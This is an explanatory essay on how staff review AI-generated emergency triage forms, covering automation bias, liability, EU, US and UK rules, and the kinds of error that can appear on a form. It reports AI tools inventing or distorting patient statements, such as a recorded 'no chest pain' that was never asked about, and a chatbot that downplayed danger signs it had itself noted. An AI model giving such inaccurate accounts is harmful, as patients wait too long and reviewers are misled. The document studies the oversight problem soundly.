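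The most practical reply from supporters of risk-based checking is to sort patients using facts that the tool did not collect. Staff can measure every arrival's vital signs, and a heart rate of 125 should move a patient out of the routine group whatever the form contains. Hospital records may also show chemotherapy or blood thinners. These safeguards would catch some patients like the man with back pain, but others with a stroke, an early heart attack or suicidal thoughts can have normal readings. Normal readings should therefore never lower a patient's urgency on their own. In the ChatGPT Health test, adding normal blood results made a suicide-crisis banner disappear.

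Random sampling addresses a different part of the objection. When staff choose forms by chance, the tool's assessment cannot keep a whole category of error out of review indefinitely. But rare errors take a long time to show up. If 10,000 routine forms include ten missed emergencies, a 10 percent sample will contain one of them on average, and about a third of such samples will contain none. Reviewers also have to compare each sampled form with something outside it, such as the patient's eventual diagnosis, or they will not notice a question the tool failed to ask. It would be better for nurses to fully interview some randomly chosen arrivals before seeing their forms. This would protect those patients and reveal what the tool fails to ask.

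Supporters can also point out that a nurse who reads every form is no more likely to notice a symptom that nobody recorded. This is a good reply to a rule that staff must read every form. It is a much weaker reply to a rule that a nurse must assess every patient before the form counts, because that nurse can ask the missing question. The safeguards also use up some of the time that risk-based checking was supposed to save, since measuring everyone's vital signs, keeping a nurse watching the waiting room and interviewing a random few patients in full amount to a good part of ordinary triage.

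## The view that staff checking is too weak to rely on

Checking every form and checking by risk both rely on a person noticing the tool's mistakes. Some physicians, legal scholars and social scientists think hospitals should not count on that. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warned against relying too heavily on human vigilance to keep AI in health care safe. Green (2021), a public policy scholar, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight required. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, described how the operators of a reactor and an airliner took the blame for failures in systems they only partly controlled.

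These writers have wider subjects than triage forms, but their argument carries over as four premises:

1. People are bad at watching for rare errors.
2. As a tool improves, its errors become rarer and its reviewers less alert.
3. A required signature lets developers and hospitals treat the risk as handled.
4. When a patient comes to harm, the blame falls on whoever signed.

People who hold this view conclude that a hospital should not treat staff review as its main safeguard. Their claims about signatures and blame depend on their claims about attention, because developers and hospitals would be right to relax if reviewers caught nearly every error.

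### Watching for rare errors

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing a machine's output. Research on automation gives reason to doubt that they will review it well. People monitor automated systems poorly, especially reliable ones, and may grow less watchful the longer nothing goes wrong. Hospitals also buy AI tools to save time, and clinicians can save that time only by reading less carefully than if they were doing the work themselves.

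Suppose a nurse reviews 60 forms a shift and the tool makes a dangerous error on one form in 200. The nurse will encounter such an error every three or four shifts. If the developer makes the tool ten times safer, the nurse will encounter one about every 33 shifts, after reading nearly 2,000 forms without one.

Better tools can still make patients safer overall, even if reviewers become less alert. If a tool makes 50 dangerous errors in 10,000 forms and reviewers catch 40 percent of them, 30 get through. If an improved version makes 5 and its less alert reviewers catch 20 percent, 4 get through. Almost all of the improvement comes from the tool. At one minute per form, reviewers of the improved version still spend 167 hours reading 10,000 forms to catch one error.

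These numbers are invented, and AHRQ says only that vigilance may decline, so they are not a forecast for triage. But the tendency is well documented in other clinical tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which even very experienced radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions.

### Errors that no single reviewer could see

Even a perfectly alert nurse would miss some failures. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospitalisations, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not work out how the model performed overall.

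A triage tool could fail in the same way. If it tended to place older patients with vague symptoms at level 3 when they belonged at level 2, each form might look defensible, and the pattern would show up only when somebody compared thousands of forms with the patients' outcomes. A hospital's location can also matter. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) recounts legal scholar Nicholson Price's example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others. It had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease.

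The sepsis case poses one problem for this view, because the hospitals had neglected the testing and monitoring that its supporters want in place of human vigilance. The case is good evidence that somebody needs to do this work, but it gives little reason to expect that hospitals will.

### What a signature does for everyone else

Green's second complaint is that requiring a person to approve each output makes it easier for organisations to accept a doubtful algorithm, gives false assurance, and lets vendors and agencies avoid answering for harm. In a hospital, a manager who hears that an intake tool undertriages asthma can reply that a nurse signs every form, which may end the discussion.

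Developers also benefit from staff review. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that a system sold as support for clinicians is cheaper and quicker to bring to market than one sold as making diagnoses. Having a person review the output is part of the reason a product can take this easier route.

The argument has since appeared in the main medical journals. In *Who's really in the loop?*, published in The Lancet, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) wrote that human oversight of health AI works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection. In *Clinician in the loop*, published in The BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argued that this oversight moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The claim that a hospital spends less on testing once it has a nurse's signature is plausible, but it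 rests on reasoning about incentives, and neither article measures the reduction.

### Who takes the blame

Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in a crucial tank, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing it mainly to human error.

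Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but they were acting on wrong information in a control room that other people had designed. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system. A nurse who has to approve a triage form from its summary, with no transcript and no time to see the patient, is in much the same position as those operators.

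Lawton and colleagues make the argument in legal terms, calling the clinician a "liability sink" and explaining that a patient will usually find it easier and cheaper to prove a clinician's negligence than a defect in opaque software. The employer normally pays, but only after the clinician is found at fault. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* adds that a software company with no prospect of liability has little reason to make its product work better than profit requires.

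Fear of blame can also distort the review. In an example from Toro-Tobon and colleagues, a thyroid specialist judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. To overrule the tool, the specialist must write a justification, reassure the patient and risk a claim for delayed diagnosis if the tool is right. A triage nurse who must explain every disagreement with the suggested level, but never an acceptance, has a similar reason to accept it.

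It is unclear how often reviewers will take the blame. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The prediction that reviewers will be blamed therefore rests mostly on evidence from other industries and on legal reasoning.

### What supporters would rely on instead

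Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned human oversight, and then to put both to public review. A hospital following this rule would have to show that its nurses catch errors on the forms, at the speed they would actually work, before it could list nurse review as a safeguard.

Price wants regulators to test medical AI with minimal clinician involvement, so that the result reflects the tool's own performance and holds in places with few experts. Sánchez describes a screening system for diabetic eye disease that passed such a test. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of healthy people, with no specialist rereading the images. But that system looks for one disease in one kind of image. To show with 95 percent confidence that an intake tool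 undertriages fewer than 1 percent of emergencies, a hospital would need about 300 emergencies in a row without a miss. For a rare condition such as a torn aorta, one hospital might need decades to see that many patients.

The FDA, the US medical device regulator, has begun to discuss tests of this kind. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2026, invited comments on evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper describes a possible competency assessment, loosely based on how physicians train and qualify, but sets no policy. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that tools for patients may need tighter controls than tools for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise a mistake.

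Automatic checks would take over some of the checking that now depends on staff attention. Software can hold back a form that lacks an answer to a required question, as reliably at night as during the day. Developers can also design tools to prevent some errors. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* (2026) describes Symptio, a tool that takes histories from outpatients. One component talks to the patient and another writes the clinical text, which should make the tool less likely to start interpreting symptoms while it is still asking about them. The design also keeps a physician's approval.

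After launch, staff would monitor the tool across many patients. Stanford Medicine (2025) summarises an expert report calling for systems like those that track the effects of drugs after they go on sale. For triage, this would mean comparing each suggested level with what followed, such as an admission to intensive care, and breaking the results down by age, language and complaint. Somebody also needs the power to act on the findings. Abulibdeh and colleagues would give communities a role in governing these tools, with authority to suspend harmful ones.

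The same article proposes moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. Lawton and colleagues discuss a milder proposal, an insurance pool funded by both clinicians and developers. They also suggest having the software supply information without a recommendation. An intake tool built this way would report the patient's answers without suggesting an ESI level, so the nurse would be answerable for their own decision.

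### Whether a reviewer can make things worse

In the August 2026 JAMA article *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and former White House health adviser, and three co-authors go further than anyone above. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, a human who corrects it will probably lower the quality of care. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes their evidence. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, adding a human improved results where humans were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better. Experts tend to distrust algorithms, so they overrule good advice as well as bad.

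Some of the evidence concerns the task an intake tool performs. In simulated consultations, physician judges rated AMIE, the Google system from the Boston study, favourably for drawing out patients' complaints 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for physicians. Two of the four authors have a financial stake, since Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

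In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians*, Ranji objects that improving measurable steps in care does not necessarily make patients healthier. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI system improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed as often as before. People and AI have also worked well together in large trials. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. That trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it cannot show which arrangement is best.

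The argument fails for triage because its condition has not been shown to hold. AI may well take a better history than a hurried nurse, but that does not show that it assigns urgency better than a nurse who also examines the patient.

### Too weak to rely on, or useless

Most people who hold this view say only that review is insufficient. Green warns against simply dropping human oversight, and Adler-Milstein and colleagues suggest ways to make vigilance more effective. Medical Protection (2025), an organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, expects clinicians eventually to become the weak link but considers them essential for now. Price would keep clinicians in the loop for the time being, with clear and limited duties.

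Even a weak check removes some errors, which is a reason not to abolish staff review. If reviewers catch 40 percent of 50 dangerous errors, 20 patients avoid a wrong triage level. Abolishing review would help patients only if the false assurance it creates does more harm than those 20 errors would, and nobody has shown that it does. A hospital can also address false assurance directly, by not treating a reviewer's signature as proof that the form is safe.

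Other high-risk industries accept that checks are imperfect and use several in sequence. If an automatic check misses 30 percent of errors, a nurse misses 60 percent of what remains and a later reassessment misses half of the rest, only 9 percent get through. This calculation holds only if the checks fail independently. At Three Mile Island every safety system had at least one duplicate, and several failed together. Similarly, everyone who works from the same conversation can overlook the same missing entry, so an extra check has to bring in new information to be useful.

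The best reply to this view is that the reviewer may be the only person who sees the patient. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want an AI model to treat them in an emergency room, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026) likewise describes the reviewer as the person in the room who presumably knows the patient. This is a decisive argument against letting the form replace the nurse's assessment, but it doesn't support relying on a nurse who approves forms from a back office.

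A department could apply this argument by asking whether it would let the tool order the queue if nobody checked the forms. If not, it is relying on its reviewers as the main safeguard, whatever its policy calls them, and it needs evidence that they catch important errors.

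## What laws and professional rules require

Most of the main rules on AI or emergency care in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom require developers and hospitals to make review possible, for instance by giving qualified staff the information and authority to disagree with the tool. None of them sets a minimum catch rate (the share of visible errors that a reviewer corrects). Several of the most detailed duties do not apply yet, and whether they will apply to a given intake tool may depend on whether it only fills in a form or also judges urgency.

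### European Union: what applies now and what comes later

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and point 5(d) mentions emergency healthcare patient triage systems. The European Commission treats triage systems themselves as listed, although the clumsy wording, read literally, covers systems that dispatch triage systems.

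The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and a year later for regulated products such as medical devices. In late July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now start on August 2, 2028 for a triage tool that is a medical device and needs an outside assessment before sale, and on December 2, 2027 for any other high-risk triage tool. Under EU device rules, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an outside assessment, so a tool that makes clinical judgments may well get the later date.

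Tools already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a tool is intended for public authorities, its developer and users must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. A private hospital could therefore install an intake tool in autumn 2027 and use it for years without taking on the new duties, provided the design stayed the same. Tools built on language models may lose the exemption sooner, because developers often replace the underlying model, as Google's researchers did halfway through the Boston study. It is debatable whether such a replacement counts as a significant change.

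Since July 27, 2026, hospitals have had to take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they use. The earlier version of this duty required hospitals to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, but the new version expressly does not require them to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. Courts could treat a suggested urgency level the same way if nurses almost always accept it, although lending and triage differ in many respects.

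### What reviewers and hospitals will have to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, especially where a system gives recommendations for human decisions.

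The article requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. This is closer to checking in proportion to risk than to requiring a nurse to open every form. The article requires people to verify each result in one case, remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces), where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It sets no equivalent requirement for triage.

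Article 26 sets out the duties of the hospital, which the Act calls the deployer. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. A reception clerk would probably lack the competence to oversee urgency levels, and a nurse who needs a supervisor's permission to change a level lacks the authority. Support should include enough time, so a limit of ten seconds per form would be hard to defend. But the article specifies no minimum time and lets hospitals organise their own staff.

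The hospital must also:

- monitor the tool in use, and suspend it if there is reason to think that, even when staff follow the instructions, it may pose an unreasonable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- report serious incidents immediately, to the developer first and then to the authorities;
- keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them;
- inform staff and their representatives before introducing the tool at work.

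For tools that are high-risk under Annex III, it must also tell patients. The monitoring duties could expose failures that no single reviewer would see, but only if someone compares the records with what happened to the patients.

The duty on automation bias may be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how many forms a nurse checks per hour. An inspector can confirm that the warning exists much more easily than that a nurse remembers it during a night shift.

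Technical standards could eventually make "effectively overseen" more precise. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard on quality management had appeared by then. Developers who follow such standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding duties.

### Whether filling in a form counts as triage

A developer could argue that its tool only writes down what patients say and that the nurse does the triage. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, contain the most detailed official discussion of this argument. The Commission took comments until July 23. Such guidelines give the Commission's reading of the Act and do not bind courts.

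An AI system can still be high-risk if a nurse reviews the form, because its class depends on its intended purpose. The Commission states that a developer cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement. Its examples of high-risk systems include AI that prioritises patients in emergency departments, even if the AI performs no clinical assessment.

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III. Two of its grounds could fit an intake tool. One covers narrow procedural tasks, and the Act's examples include turning unstructured data into structured data, much as an intake tool does when it puts a patient's words into fields. The other covers tasks that only prepare for someone else's assessment.

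The Commission interprets both grounds narrowly. A system that gives a score or ranking, or marks information as more or less useful, does more than a procedural task. One that makes a specific recommendation about a case does more than prepare for an assessment. The exemption is meant for systems that do not materially influence the decision.

Three of the Commission's emergency examples show which systems count as high-risk. A system that shows rescuers casualties' locations and body temperatures is exempt, because it presents facts without evaluating them for triage. Software that transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords falls outside the listing. But software that analyses a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency, and helps the call-taker classify it, is high-risk even though a person makes the decision.

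A red-flag alert in an intake tool does much the same thing as the last example, which could make an exemption harder to get. A developer could improve its chance of an exemption by removing the alerts, but this would make the tool more dangerous. Hospitals should be suspicious of a tool that has avoided the high-risk class in this way.

The closest comparison with an intake form comes from applications for public benefits. *Essential Services*, the European Commission's page of examples, exempts a system that transcribes and summarises an applicant's conversation with a case handler, in so far as the handler is present and can check the summary. Staff are usually not present when a patient completes an intake form and review it later, so this reasoning would not exempt most intake tools. The page also exempts a system that summarises medical reports for a handler who must review the relevant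 information in those reports before deciding. The equivalent in an emergency department would be a nurse who must check the transcript before using the form.

A developer also cannot obtain the exemption by dividing the product into parts. If one component writes the form and another turns it into an urgency level, the Commission assesses them together. A system cannot qualify if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their health. Recording that a patient reports chest pain is not an evaluation, but predicting from the answers how ill the patient is probably would be.

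Applied to intake tools that are high-risk only because of Annex III, the draft points to these results:

| What the tool does | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Asks fixed questions and copies the answers into fields | Exempt, or outside the listing |
| Chooses its own questions and writes a summary | Uncertain |
| Alerts staff to possible emergencies | High-risk |
| Suggests an urgency level or orders the queue | High-risk |

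Many tools built on language models fall in the uncertain row. The better reading is that such a tool is high-risk if nurses set urgency from its form, because its questions determine which facts reach the nurse. The argument against this is that the tool supplies only facts and the nurse can ask for more. That argument is more persuasive if the nurse interviews every patient afterwards.

Developers assess for themselves whether the exemption applies. It does not cover tools that are high-risk because they are medical devices that need outside assessment, even if the developer describes them as only filling in forms.

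### United States: software that a nurse can check

In the United States, whether a nurse can check a tool's reasoning helps determine whether the FDA regulates the tool at all. The 21st Century Cures Act, passed in 2016, excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not process medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
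2. It displays or analyses medical information, about the patient or in general.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives the professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on January 6, 2026. The guidance is not binding, but it shows which software the agency is likely to pursue.

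Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes the new reading of the third condition as more permissive toward software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. The relaxation is aimed at cases where only one option is clinically appropriate, but according to an analysis in the National Law Review, the FDA does not explain how it will judge that. Nurses often disagree about the right urgency level for a patient, so it is unclear whether a tool that suggests a single ESI level would benefit from the change.

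The other change concerns software for time-critical decisions, which failed the third condition under the 2022 guidance. According to the National Law Review, the FDA has removed most of that language, though a statement to the same effect remains in at least one place, possibly by mistake. The agency now considers urgency and the degree of automation under the fourth condition. Mondaq links this to automation bias, which the FDA considers a greater risk when professionals have too little time to weigh other information. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* gives a stricter interpretation of the guidance, under which time-critical software is still a device.

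On either reading, a tool that suggests urgency levels is unlikely to avoid regulation as a medical device, because triage nurses have only minutes to decide. If the form shows level 3 without giving reasons, the nurse cannot independently review the basis for it, and even a full explanation is of limited use if the nurse has no time to read it.

A tool that only summarises patient data is more likely to escape regulation, because JD Supra lists such summaries among the functions that may fall outside it. The US and EU rules therefore both favour tools that do not assign an urgency level, although a summary can still omit an important fact.

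The exclusion applies only to software for professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still cover device software for patients and caregivers. The CITI Program, which provides research training, reports that software generally counts as a device if it gives patients or caregivers recommendations. An intake tool that asks questions and passes the answers to a nurse gives the patient no recommendation, but a tool that tells the patient the symptoms are not urgent probably does.

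Device regulation concerns the safety and effectiveness of the product, and does not by itself require a nurse to check each form. Software can fall outside device regulation because a professional is able to check it, even if those who use it seldom do.

### EMTALA: who must examine the patient

The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA), passed in 1986, applies to hospitals that have an emergency department and participate in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Nearly all hospitals with emergency departments participate. When someone comes to the department and asks for care, the hospital must provide an appropriate screening examination to determine whether they have an emergency condition. Federal regulations require a qualified person to perform the examination, and the hospital's bylaws or rules must state who is qualified.

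Triage does not satisfy this duty. Under the federal government's instructions to hospital inspectors, triage sets the order in which staff see patients, while the screening examination determines whether there is an emergency. Even a good intake form cannot replace the examination, and a hospital that sent a patient home based on the form alone would risk a violation.

EMTALA does not require anyone to check the form, and it sets no maximum wait for the examination. Very long waits can still break the law. In *Correa v. Hospital San Francisco* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against a hospital in Puerto Rico. By her family's account, a woman with chest pain received a number and waited about two hours before leaving to seek care elsewhere. She died that day. A hospital could face a similar claim if it relied on an unchecked form to put such a patient at the back of the queue,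 and blaming the software would be a poor defence.

### California and Texas

Two state laws make human review a legal condition, and they affect intake very differently. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's health that generative AI writes for clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices. Each message must say that AI produced it and explain how to reach a human. If a licensed or certified provider reads and reviews the message first, the provider's organisation can omit both the notice and the contact instructions.

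Nobody can review each reply in a live conversation before the patient sees it, so a California hospital whose intake tool discusses symptoms will normally need the notice required by AB 3030. In a text chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. The triage form goes to staff, not to the patient, so a hospital can comply with AB 3030 without anyone checking the form.

Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, comes closer to requiring universal review. It lets practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on diagnosis or treatment based on a patient's record, if they review all the records AI creates. The review must meet the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and practitioners must tell patients that they use AI. Civil penalties start at $5,000 for a negligent violation and can reach $250,000 for a knowing violation committed for financial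 gain.

Whether the law covers a triage form depends on what "diagnostic purposes" means. A possible diagnosis in the summary's assessment section would probably bring the form under the law, but an urgency level alone might not. The law also sets no review deadline tied to the queue, so a physician who checks the form only when seeing the patient may comply, even though the patient has already waited.

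### United Kingdom

UK data protection law requires more than a person's nominal involvement. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. The Act's new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026 and apply to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. They do not mention triage, but a decision that delays emergency treatment should qualify.

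Health data has extra protection. An organisation may not base a significant decision on it through automation alone unless the person explicitly consents or the decision meets narrow conditions, which include a substantial public interest. Consent is a weak basis in a waiting room, where a frightened patient may think refusing means not being seen. If an organisation makes such a decision automatically, it must let the person contest it and obtain human intervention, but these rights are of little use to a patient who doesn't know their place in the queue.

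The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, has long advised that reviewers must have the authority and competence to change a decision, and that token review does not count. A nurse who accepts every triage level without reading the form would probably fail this standard. If the nurse assesses each patient before the level affects the queue, the nurse's involvement is clearly meaningful.

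Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or monitoring. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI that listens to consultations and writes notes suggests how this might apply to triage forms. Software that only produces a transcript a clinician can easily verify is probably not a device, but software that uses generative AI to write a summary probably is. By that reasoning, an intake tool could be a device in Britain even if it doesn't suggest an urgency level. However, much software of this kind falls into the lowest risk class, in which manufacturers declare their own compliance without an outside assessment.

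NHS England's clinical safety standards come closest to testing whether staff review works. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. Both the manufacturer and the organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained to manage clinical risks, and keep a log of hazards, the controls against them and the risk that remains.

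For an intake tool, one hazard might be a form that omits a red flag, so a patient with sepsis waits too long. If the hospital lists nurse review as the control, it has to justify the claim that review lowers the risk enough. A skeptical safety officer would ask what the nurse can see and how many of these errors nurses catch. But the standard doesn't specify what share of errors nurses must catch, and a hospital can support its claim with reasoned argument instead of a trial.

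### Duties that come with a licence

Nurses also have professional duties whichever tool the hospital buys. In the UK, the Nursing and Midwifery Council's Code requires them to identify and assess signs of worsening health accurately, and nurses who seriously breach the Code can lose their registration. US states regulate nursing through their own practice acts and boards. Under guidelines from the National Council of State Boards of Nursing and the American Nurses Association, nurses cannot delegate nursing judgment. These guidelines are about delegation to other people, but it is natural to extend them to software.

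The position statements from emergency physicians and nurses support a clinician's final authority over care, but they are not law. A hospital can make them binding on its staff by adopting them as policy, and a court may treat them as evidence of what a careful professional would do. A court could therefore find a nurse at fault for accepting a plainly wrong triage level, even if no AI rule required anyone to review the form.

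The table sets out the position in December 2026. Only the EU AI Act duties in its first row have yet to start.

| Rule | Who must review | What | When | Does the rule test whether review is effective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Competent, trained people with authority | The operation of a high-risk tool, not necessarily each form | While the tool is in use | Partly: the design must allow effective oversight, but there is no catch rate |
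| EU GDPR, Article 22 | A person with real influence on the decision | Significant decisions that software would otherwise make alone | Before the decision, or afterwards if the patient contests it | Partly: a court can examine how heavily people rely on a score |
| US Cures Act, with FDA guidance | A health professional, if the software is to avoid device regulation | The basis for each recommendation | Before relying on it | No: the test is whether the software makes review possible |
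| EMTALA | A person the hospital designates as qualified | The patient, not the form | No fixed limit, but extreme delay can be a violation | No |
| California AB 3030 | A licensed or certified provider, if the organisation wants to omit the AI notice | AI-written messages to patients about their health | Before the patient receives them | No |
| Texas SB 1188 | The practitioner who uses AI for diagnostic purposes | All records the AI creates | No deadline tied to the queue | No: the review must meet medical-record standards |
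| UK data protection law | A person with meaningful involvement | Significant decisions about the patient | Before the decision, or afterwards on request | Partly: token review does not count |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations | No reviewer specified | The product's safety and performance | Before sale and during use | No |
| NHS standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 | A clinical safety officer | Hazards and the controls against them | Before use and after significant changes | Most nearly: the organisation must justify its controls, but no catch rate applies |
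| Nursing codes and licensing rules | The nurse | The nurse's own assessment of the patient | Whenever the nurse gives care | Only case by case, usually after a complaint |

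## Which errors a reviewer can and cannot find on the form

Even a legal minimum for the catch rate would leave out many errors, because the rate counts only those a reviewer could have seen. A hospital could truthfully report that its nurses correct nine in ten visible errors while the most dangerous errors on its forms are not counted. How much review can achieve depends on where the evidence of each error is.

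| Where the evidence lies | Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The form alone | Contradictions, impossible values, blank fields | Symptoms that begin after the patient arrived |
| The transcript | Statements that the tool altered, invented or left out of the summary | A symptom recorded as denied although the tool never asked about it |
| The patient | Facts that nobody asked for or the patient never mentioned, and signs that somebody has to see or measure | Breathlessness that never came up |
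| Data on many patients | Differences in how the tool treats groups of patients or kinds of complaint | Lower urgency for frequent visitors than for equally ill people |

Each error belongs in the first row that would reveal it. A nurse who has only the form can find the errors in the first row, but can at best suspect the others.

### An invented case of indigestion

A 58-year-old woman arrives at 10:55 and types that she has "a tight feeling high up, probably indigestion". She is having a heart attack, which can feel like indigestion. She thinks her jaw aches because of a tooth and that she was breathless on the way in because she was hurrying.

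The tool treats this as a stomach complaint. It asks about meals, vomiting, dark stools, medicines and how bad the pain is. It never asks about jaw pain or breathlessness, and she doesn't mention them. The form then contains these entries:

- Main complaint: indigestion
- Started: 11:40
- Pain: 6 out of 10
- Chest pain: no
- Summary: mild indigestion, no vomiting, no dark stools
- From hospital records: 14 emergency visits in the past year
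- Suggested ESI level: 4

Every field has an entry, so the form reads as complete. She belongs at level 2.

### Errors on the face of the form

If a form lists a patient's symptoms as starting 45 minutes after she arrived, a clerk or software can spot that the time must be wrong. A nurse would also notice if the form described pain rated 6 out of 10 as mild.

Some visible contradictions are much more serious, like the asthma explanation in the ChatGPT Health test that noted a danger sign and then played it down. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety* reports that in complex cases the tool often reassured users even when it had identified dangerous symptoms. A nurse who read such an explanation next to a low urgency level could see the problem without the transcript. This supports reading forms, since some of the worst errors in the best-known test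 of a health chatbot were of the easiest kind to find. But the form has to include the danger sign, and the reader has to recognise it. A clerk would probably not know that a routine appointment is wrong for early respiratory failure.

Suppose the reviewer in the indigestion case corrects the start time to 10:40 and changes "mild" to "moderate". The form is now consistent, but the patient is still at level 4.

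### Errors that need the transcript

The patient described a tight feeling and guessed at the cause. The form records her guess as the complaint and omits the tightness. Sorin and Klang warn of the same change when a patient says "I think this is anxiety" and the summary gives anxiety as the cause. A summary can also give an exact start date when the patient was unsure, or present a relative's observation as the patient's own. Nobody can detect these changes from the form, because the altered sentence reads as fluently as a true one.

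The entry "Chest pain: no" is worse. The tool never asked her about chest pain, so she never denied it. The false "no" fills a field that might have prompted a nurse to ask if it had been left blank.

Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, use this error as their example of an invented statement, with a note that records "no chest pain" when nobody had discussed it. Between August 2024 and January 2025, they tested seven commercial AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the clinical note, on recordings of the same eight acted consultations. They compared the notes with a transcript that people had checked, and four doctors rated how serious each error was on a five-point scale. The last column shows the share of errors with an average rating of at least 4, the point at which an error could delay a diagnosis or affect treatment.

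| Kind of error | Share of all errors | Share of that kind rated serious |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83.8% | 5.3% |
| Factual inaccuracy | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| Invented statement | 7.8% | 18.8% |

Invented statements were more than three times as likely as omissions to be serious, but omissions were so common that they made up 60 percent of the serious errors.

Reviewers have to check for invented statements and omissions in different ways. When a sentence on the form is invented, a reviewer can look for its source in the transcript and find none. An omission leaves nothing on the form to look up, so the reviewer has to read the whole conversation and notice what is missing. Linking each entry to the patient's own reply would help a great deal with inventions but hardly at all with omissions.

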